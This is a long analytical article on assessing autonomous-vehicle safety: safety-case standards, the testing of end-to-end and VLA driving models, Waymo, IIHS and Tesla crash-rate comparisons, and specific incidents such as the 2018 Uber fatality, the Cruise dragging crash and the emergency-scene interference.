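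At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road stops in about 11 metres. If a wet road allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres. A simulator that assumes a dry road would show the car stopping before it reaches a child who is 15 metres away when braking begins. On the wet road, the real car would hit that child at about 12 mph.

The safety case no longer supports the claim for wet days, although the reviewer hasn't shown that the taxis are dangerous. The company could repeat the track runs on a wet surface and correct the simulator, but simulating more conflicts without that correction wouldn't help. It could also remove rain from the operational design domain and keep the taxis in the depot when it rains, in which case the existing evidence would be enough.

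Some engineers want authors to write such objections into the case from the start. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which authors record counterarguments, or "defeaters", beside the claims they challenge. This makes known weaknesses harder to overlook, although authors can still fail to think of a counterargument or accept a weak answer to one.

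### What the technical standards cover

Several technical standards guide this work, and they address different reasons why a car might hit someone, such as a pedestrian crossing the road at dusk.

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A loose cable blanks the camera |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without any fault | The camera works as designed, but low sun hides the pedestrian |
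| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training pictures included too few people in wheelchairs |
| ISO 34502 | Choosing and running test scenarios | Nobody tested a pedestrian against low sun |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | The evidence on sensors and training doesn't support the claim about dusk |

The older standard, ISO 26262, suits parts that either work or break. Self-driving cars made ISO 21448 necessary because a camera and its software can work exactly as specified and still fail to detect a person. Machine learning complicates this further because developers rely on training examples instead of a full written specification of what a pedestrian looks like. ISO published a separate document on AI in 2024 for this reason.

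Liu and colleagues object that these standards focus on the vehicle and its parts, and so cannot establish how the car behaves among other road users. The objection is fair for ISO 26262, since a car with no faults can still cut in front of a cyclist. It is less fair for ISO 34502, which allows a developer to test a car against the performance of a competent and careful human driver, much as Waymo does. But a company could follow all five standards and still not know how often its cars will crash. The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to estimate that rate.

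### When one network does the driving

A safety case for a modular car can give each module its own sub-claim, for example that perception detects pedestrians at 40 metres, and testers can check each one separately. An end-to-end network may have no separate list of pedestrians to check. If it fails to brake for a dummy child, testers can't easily tell whether it failed to detect the dummy or detected it and planned the wrong response. They also can't use the Michigan team's shortcut of supplying the true positions of objects, because the network takes camera images as input. Testing it in simulation therefore requires artificial images realistic enough to stand in for real ones.

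Vision-language-action (VLA) models add another difficulty. These networks take in camera images and written or spoken instructions, and produce driving commands along with an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator. The paper starts with a standard hazard analysis, which covers what could go wrong in each situation, how severe and how likely it would be, and whether anyone could control it. It then adds what a passenger might say, because an instruction such as "reverse" is reasonable in an empty car park but deadly if a pedestrian is behind the car.

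The case therefore needs two sub-claims, that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. Without the second, a car that refused everything would pass. Yu and colleagues divide both sub-claims into nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Nine situations are manageable, but the number of things a passenger might say in each is unlimited, and passing a test of 1,000 phrasings does not guarantee that the car will respond correctly to the next one. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later work.

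The paper gives developers a template for such an argument. It doesn't establish that SimLingo is safe on a street, because its top claim applies only inside the simulator. Most of the new hazards it identifies come from language, so they don't arise in an end-to-end car that takes no instructions beyond a destination. For both kinds of car, it is hard to find sub-claims that can be tested separately.

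Modular cars have a milder version of this problem, because modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, as Waymo's did in Austin. Tests of the whole car, like those at Mcity, work for either design, but end-to-end cars depend on them more.

### Who marks the work

Developers usually write their own safety cases and decide whether they are good enough. Waymo selects the scenarios, designs the model driver, sets its reaction time and judges the result. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe a new release that had more simulated collisions with pedestrians than the previous one. The reviewers found that it braked earlier and harder where the old version had passed pedestrians closely. They considered this more cautious, and because the software still met the standard, they required no further testing. Their explanation is plausible, but a company that wants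 to launch has an incentive to accept it. Liu and colleagues complain that companies disclose little about their test procedures and that no systematic outside testing programme exists.

Companies can reasonably argue that they should write the safety case because nobody else knows the system well enough, but that is a poor reason to let them assess it as well. Waymo publishes some of its methods, including unflattering details such as the 106 missing scenarios, so outsiders can criticise them.

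Its main reply is independent auditing. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and watched remote assistance work on site. They confirmed that Waymo's procedures met industry guidance and an international standard for assurance arguments. This makes it less likely that Waymo's safety case is a set of documents nobody follows. But the safety case audit covered how Waymo builds and manages its argument, and a company can follow a sound procedure and still reach a wrong conclusion about its cars.

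Outside testing of the car itself would answer the criticism more directly. Developers could tune their software to pass public, fixed tests, but Liu and colleagues reduce that risk by changing the traffic on every lap. An outside tester wouldn't need to repeat all 13,000 of Waymo's scenarios. If the company's results were wrong in 5% of them, a random sample of 70 would have a 97% chance of including at least one wrong result. Sampling couldn't reveal scenarios missing from Waymo's library, so the tester would also have to bring some of their own.

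## Crash rates on public roads

Once driverless cars carry passengers, researchers can count real crashes instead of simulating them. To compare driverless cars with human drivers, they need the number of crashes and miles driven for each group under comparable conditions. Most of the dispute is over which conditions are comparable.

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind, covering its 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, its rates give these approximate counts:

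| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other people caused, and injuries to anyone involved, whether or not they were in the Waymo.

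The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, so chance could have affected it substantially. A fleet would have three or fewer serious crashes only 2.5% of the time if the true average for this distance were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing these averages by the 58 crashes expected gives 15% and 1%, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The same calculation for injuries of any severity gives a narrower interval, 79% to 85%, because it uses about 180 crashes.

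### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Driverless-car companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies had to report even trivial damage if the automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. Of the Waymo collisions with speed-change estimates, 41% changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such minor crashes to the police.

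Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, though they must still report those that involved only one vehicle or in which the driverless car struck something. No database of human drivers' crashes follows the same rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing rates of minor damage. It concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must still report in full.

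NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68 to get its human benchmark. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

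Comparisons with human drivers should also account for location, because taxis spend more of their time in busy districts. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, using areas of about half a square mile. In July 2024 the weighting raised the injury benchmark by 29% and the airbag benchmark by 18%.

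Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A Waymo that travels 100 miles and then collides with a human driver has done equally badly, but its record shows one crash in 100 miles because Waymo's total doesn't include the other car's miles. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the lower number would unfairly make it look much worse.

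The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so the results don't show how safely its cars drive there or whether California was right to bar them from freeways.

Waymo's main figures don't adjust for the time of day, which probably understates its advantage over human drivers. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes a company study that did adjust for it over the first 127 million miles. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were at least twice the average, and Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as human drivers do. The study estimated that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, with 53% of that reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The fleet did better than human drivers at every time of day, but much of its advantage comes from hours when more human drivers are drunk or tired.

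### The insurers' institute study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, dealt with the reporting problem by removing the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, rather than adding the crashes that human drivers don't report.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or it wasn't really a crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car. They read the written description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's name on its side. They settled most cases by a two-to-one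 majority and the rest by discussion.

Only 159 incidents, or 22%, may have passed that test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

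The pooled human rate weights each city by how much people drive there, but Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles instead gives a 67% reduction, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

The researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report matters more. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers considered too minor to report, and there was no sign of police in about a third of those they were sure a person would report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) gave a similar task to a language model, which estimated that 26.8% of crashes were reportable in a sample restricted to match the researchers'. If that share of Waymo's crashes were reportable, its rate would rise to about 1.59 per million, still 61% below the human rate.

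### Why the city figures disagree

The two sources disagree most about San Francisco and Austin.

| City | IIHS, all reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 77% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | no Waymo injury crashes | 84% lower |

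In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate (the paper says 3%), based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

The San Francisco gap is harder to explain, because Waymo had 25 crashes there. It arises partly because the 35% figure covers all reportable crashes, while Waymo's 90% covers only those with injuries. For injury crashes alone, the gap narrows to 76% against 90%.

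The police data probably also understate the crash rate of San Francisco's human drivers. Waymo says that California police records systematically miss crashes without injuries, and the IIHS data are consistent with this. Injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco but 41% in Austin, although California and Texas have the same $1,000 reporting threshold. If the San Francisco share were also 41%, the human rate there would be about 3.1 per million instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate would be 50% lower than the human rate instead of 35%.

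The remaining difference is largely about which human drivers to count. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, because national mileage statistics come in that form. Waymo was driving mainly in San Francisco itself. Dividing the IIHS injury rates by 0.68, as Waymo does, shows how much this matters:

| City | IIHS human injury rate per million miles, after correction | Waymo's human benchmark |
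|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The sources give similar crash rates for human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles, though they cover different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the IIHS figure. Waymo's approach is better in principle because it accounts for the risks of driving downtown, but a benchmark that depends so heavily on the choice of area is suspect. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is lower than the human rate by either measure, and is 64% below even the corrected IIHS figure.

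### Which crashes remain

Waymo's peer-reviewed 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. According to Jang, it found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that type where human drivers would have had 404. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction in injury crashes, so the overall figure has hardly changed as the service has grown.

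Rear-end collisions show the smallest clear improvement, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's total. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. IIHS counted 13 reportable two-vehicle crashes in which the car behind hit a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo hit the car in front. Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, though the 40% difference could be due to chance.

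A car could also get rear-ended because it brakes without good reason. Jang checked for this across all the companies that file federal reports and found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary at impact. That doesn't rule out needless braking, which can cause a crash while the car is still moving.

Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so the method needs no mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This supports Waymo's account of where its cars do well, but a company with a very high crash rate could have the same mix of crashes.

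### Testing the criticisms

Critics point out that Waymo's own employees wrote most of the research. The IIHS study only partly addresses this concern, because it also relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd also wrote guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. The crash descriptions may be slanted. The points of contact showed that the driverless car hit someone in 26 crashes, but Jang's model, which used the companies' descriptions, classified only seven of them that way.

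Waymo responds that outsiders can download its crash list and mileage and check the results against federal records, and some have. In October 2024, after comments from two outside readers, Waymo revised its methods and began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added crashes to its total. Outsiders can't check the mileage as easily, but a modest error wouldn't change the results much. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

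Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the results might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver aids. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo have tested this using insurance claims. In a liability claim, someone asserts that the insured party owes them money, so claims come closer than crash counts to measuring blame.

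Swiss Re and Waymo's first study covered 3.8 million miles of driverless operation and found 76% fewer property damage claims per mile than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. Their larger study covered 25.3 million miles and added a comparison with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
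| Newer human-driven cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

So the age of the cars explains very little. Automatic emergency braking doesn't explain much either. Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. Fitting it to every human-driven car would therefore prevent at most an eighth of all crashes.

Comparing Waymo with other professional drivers would also be useful, but Waymo says no public data are good enough for this. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted the comparison for San Francisco, using ride-hailing data from Uber and Cruise. Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles in that trial, too few to draw strong conclusions about the service today.

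None of the five areas has much snow, so the results may not apply to snowier places. The comparison is still fair within the five areas because the human benchmark comes from the same places.

Empty cars are a more serious problem. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with an occupied one. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had involved injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, there would have been about 38% more injury crashes. Jang found that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause injuries.

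Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by as much as crashes with injuries. This shows that the cars also have fewer violent crashes. Putting fewer people at risk would be a benefit too if the empty cars didn't add traffic, but they do. At the 47.9% empty share in Waymo's California filing, replacing a one-mile drive with a Waymo ride results in almost two miles of Waymo driving.

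Here is what some of these objections would do to the 82% reduction in injury crashes, if each were applied on its own:

| Change to the comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human injuries | 74% |
| No weighting by location, at the July 2024 ratio | 77% |
| Automatic braking in every human-driven car | 80% |
| Every Waymo occupied | 75% |
| Injuries per mile with a passenger, at California's empty share | 66% |

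These estimates are rough because they use ratios from different years and places. Making the first four changes together would leave a reduction of about 47%. That is harsher than the evidence warrants, since some injuries do go unreported and some districts are more dangerous than others. The reduction therefore seems real for the places and software studied, though its exact size is uncertain.

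### Deaths and serious injuries

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. Teoh and colleagues found none involving a driverless car in the federal reports to the end of 2024. At least two involving driverless Waymos followed in 2025:

- In San Francisco in January, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a red light, killing a person in another car. One of the stationary vehicles was an empty Waymo.
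- In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

In both cases another driver or rider hit the Waymo. At the rate in the IIHS cities, human-driven vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's true average over that distance were also six, it would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. That is encouraging but not conclusive, even if the list is complete. The benchmark matters too, since according to Awan the rate of fatal crashes on Memphis's surface streets is 8.4 times Boston's.

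Waymo's count of three serious crashes may also be too low. Its city rates imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe and Scottsdale. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* quotes a federal report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If the one Phoenix-area crash in Waymo's count is the Tempe death, the count omits the Scottsdale crash.

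The crash may have been left out for an innocent reason. Waymo takes the severity from the police report and marks a case "unknown" until it has one. It may not have had the report yet, or the police may have judged the injuries less severe. Including the crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

Delays like this could make the latest figures look better than they should. Waymo reported a reduction of 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, which fits a count that stayed at three serious crashes while the mileage grew. Human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes over the last 100 million of those miles. Waymo very probably had far fewer, but it may have had some.

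Two severe crashes since June may count against Waymo's rate in future editions, although Waymo caused neither, according to the reports cited here. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that in July a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, swerved across the road and hit a Waymo, and that a woman was critically injured. In November an oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that one person had life-threatening injuries.

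### Tesla and the Chinese operators

No comparable result exists for Tesla. By February 2026 the company had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin taxis, but it hadn't published how many miles they had driven over the same period. The rate would be 35 crashes per million miles if they had driven 400,000 miles, and 10 if they had driven 1.4 million. Neither rate could be compared with Waymo's 0.67, which counts only crashes with injuries. Most of the Tesla driving in that period also had an employee aboard who could step in, so even a correct rate would reflect the car and the employee together.

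Tesla claims that nobody was injured in its first 3.1 million miles without an employee aboard. At the IIHS rate of 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers in Austin would have had about four over that distance. By the rule of three, Tesla's true rate would be below 1 per million miles, with 95% confidence. If the claim is right, it is the first real sign that the driverless Teslas do better than human drivers.

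Nobody outside Tesla has compared the claim with a benchmark for the same streets and hours. The service also closed overnight in September, so its cars were off the road during the most dangerous part of the night.

Tesla's much larger figures for supervised driving measure how often the software and a person crash when they work together, not how often the software would crash alone. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches all but one in a thousand. Together they would crash once in a million miles, but without the driver the same software would crash every 1,000 miles. Supervision also brings risks. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), watching a system drive is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and many people trust the system too much.

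Chinese companies have extensive driverless experience, but NHTSA's order doesn't apply to crashes in Wuhan. Comparing Baidu's cars with human drivers would require a list of Baidu's crashes, its driverless mileage, and human crash rates on the same streets, including crashes with minor injuries. No public dataset combines these. A company's statement that it has had no major accident can't replace such a dataset, because it leaves "major" undefined and doesn't include how many such accidents human drivers would have had.

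### Why federal reporting can't keep up

American data have a similar gap because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo is the only company whose published mileage allowed IIHS to calculate a crash rate. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but couldn't tell whether either number was good or bad.

Even for Waymo, the study took a lot of work. The records contain duplicates, and companies have blacked out some descriptions entirely. The records also don't distinguish between a remote employee who steers the car and one who only advises it. Teoh and colleagues conclude that reading the descriptions by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow. Their data ended 19 months before publication, and Waymo drove several times as far in those months as in the whole study period.

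A language model can read crash reports faster. Jang's model processed the reports up to August 2026, which contained 2,450 relevant incidents, more than three times as many as IIHS coded. But it matched the federal records on crash type only 74% of the time, and irrelevant wording changes altered its classification of whether a crash was reportable in about 18% of tests. It also couldn't recover facts that the companies had left out. The model classed 7.5% of the crashes with an injury recorded on the federal form as not reportable because the description didn't mention the injury.

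IIHS wants NHTSA to mark one complete record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and make every company report its mileage by month, place and type of operation. IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Under the current rules, regulators could be unable to calculate the crash rate of a company with 20,000 driverless cars on the road, even if it reported every crash on time.

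## What single failures show that averages hide

A crash rate doesn't distinguish between a car that never detected a pedestrian and one that detected her but had no room to stop. It also excludes an ambulance stuck behind a stalled taxi. Investigators can recover these details by studying a single failure, but they can't estimate from one case how often that failure will happen.

### Cars that worked as designed

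At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator was in the driver's seat. KQED reported that the car was doing 43 mph when its radar and lidar detected her, about six seconds before impact. At that speed, the car had roughly 115 metres in which to stop, and hard braking on a dry road would have taken about 23 metres.

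Uber's software couldn't determine whether the woman was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," the investigators wrote, as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then she was about 23 metres away, so even instant full braking would barely have been enough. Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and had not designed the system to alert the operator. The investigators found no fault messages and described the system as "operating normally", according to Connecticut Public (2018).

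The operator said she had been monitoring the system's screen, but the police concluded that she was watching a television show. In its final report, the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman, but the same software would still have been driving when the next person crossed away from a crosswalk.

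Waymo's cars had a milder gap of this kind, which led them to drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven such collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, but gives no more specific cause. Waymo finished installing the fix on 26 December 2024, so all 1,212 vehicles already had it when Waymo recalled them the following May.

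Those 16 collisions do not add to Waymo's injury rate, but they show that its software could misjudge a closed gate, which few human drivers would miss in daylight. Every recalled vehicle had the fault.

Tesla's FSD had a similar weakness in glare and fog, although a human driver was supposed to be watching. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021 and added software to detect poor camera visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency was examining six more when it upgraded the inquiry in March 2026.

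The inquiry covers the estimated 3.2 million vehicles equipped with FSD, but NHTSA has not found that all of them are defective. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after filing a federal report on it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so the agency suspects that some went unreported.

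In July the agency demanded more documents, including Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. A driver can't serve well as the backup without knowing when to take over.

An average can hide a weakness like this even when every crash is recorded. Suppose a car crashes one-fifth as often as human drivers in clear conditions, which make up 99% of its miles, and ten times as often in glare, which makes up the other 1%. If human drivers crash equally often in both, the car's overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.3 times theirs. Despite that lower overall rate, its owner should not use it when driving into a low sun.

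### When the backup does the damage

Ordinary driving rarely requires a level 4 car to reach a safe stop by itself, so a good record over millions of miles is weak evidence that it can.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and ran over her with its left wheel before it stopped. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both her and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

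The taxi was no longer detecting the woman, and its software classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision, rather than make an emergency stop and stay there as it would have after a frontal one. It moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi misjudged its position and was already in the lane next to the kerb.

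Cruise then mishandled its account of the crash. It played, or tried to play, a video for regulators in several meetings, but transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

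California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly over this failure, as Cruise acknowledged in its statement on the findings. The company dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman's (2024) study of the two commissioned reports. In a crash rate, the whole episode counts as one injury crash that a human driver started. It would have counted the same if the taxi had stayed where it was and Cruise had told regulators everything.

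Remote staff are another kind of backup. In July 2025 a Tesla taxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator, called in to help with navigation, drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

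These details became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. In July the same site reported a third crash under remote driving, in Houston. Electrek (2026) points out that nobody outside Tesla can calculate the crash rate for remote driving, because the company doesn't publish how often its operators take over. Three crashes would be alarming in 30 takeovers but not in 30,000. After surveying companies, Senator Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA that the qualifications they require of remote operators vary widely.

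### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and was empty. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in a queue facing the other way and ran into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

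Waymo said the car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit the girl, which the NTSB neither confirmed nor disputed in its preliminary account. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes about seven-eighths of a car's kinetic energy, so the braking probably spared her a much worse injury.

Given the same figures, it is also fair to ask whether 17 mph was too fast. Equal braking over an equal distance removes the same energy whatever the starting speed, so a car that began braking at the same spot at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped just short of her. This assumes she would have been in the same place when the slower car arrived. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Some careful drivers would have stayed at 15 mph beside a row of cars unloading children, while others would have legally sped up and hit her harder.

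The crash is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's record to June 2026. That total is far below the human benchmark, but engineers can't tell from it whether the car should slow down more outside schools.

### Emergency crews

A driverless car can also do harm without hitting anyone. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews, as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter went to the whole industry, but Waymo was plainly the main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

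Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short even though no part has broken. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) said the agency would hold meetings by the end of July to ask for solutions. Such meetings are a softer demand than the deadline for a fix in the headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The letter specified no penalties.

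The Next Web cites at least six incidents up to March in which police or firefighters had to take control of a Waymo, one of them during the response to a mass shooting. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, but most of that driving is nowhere near an emergency, so a per-mile rate makes the problem look smaller than it is. A fair rate would divide by the number of emergency scenes the cars encountered, just as a fair rate for the Austin school buses would divide by the number of stopped buses.

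### One fault in every car

Human drivers also freeze or panic, but they seldom all do it at once. Driverless taxis from one company run the same software and depend on the same remote staff, so one cause can make all of them fail together, which engineers call correlated failure.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is the best-documented case. In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic and other causes account for some. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, confusing stops with cars. Traffic lights began failing at noon, and the cars handled the outages for hours. Around 5 p.m. their requests for human confirmation rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo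 suspended the service.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It admits that it can't fully separate the cars' effect from the power cut's using its records.

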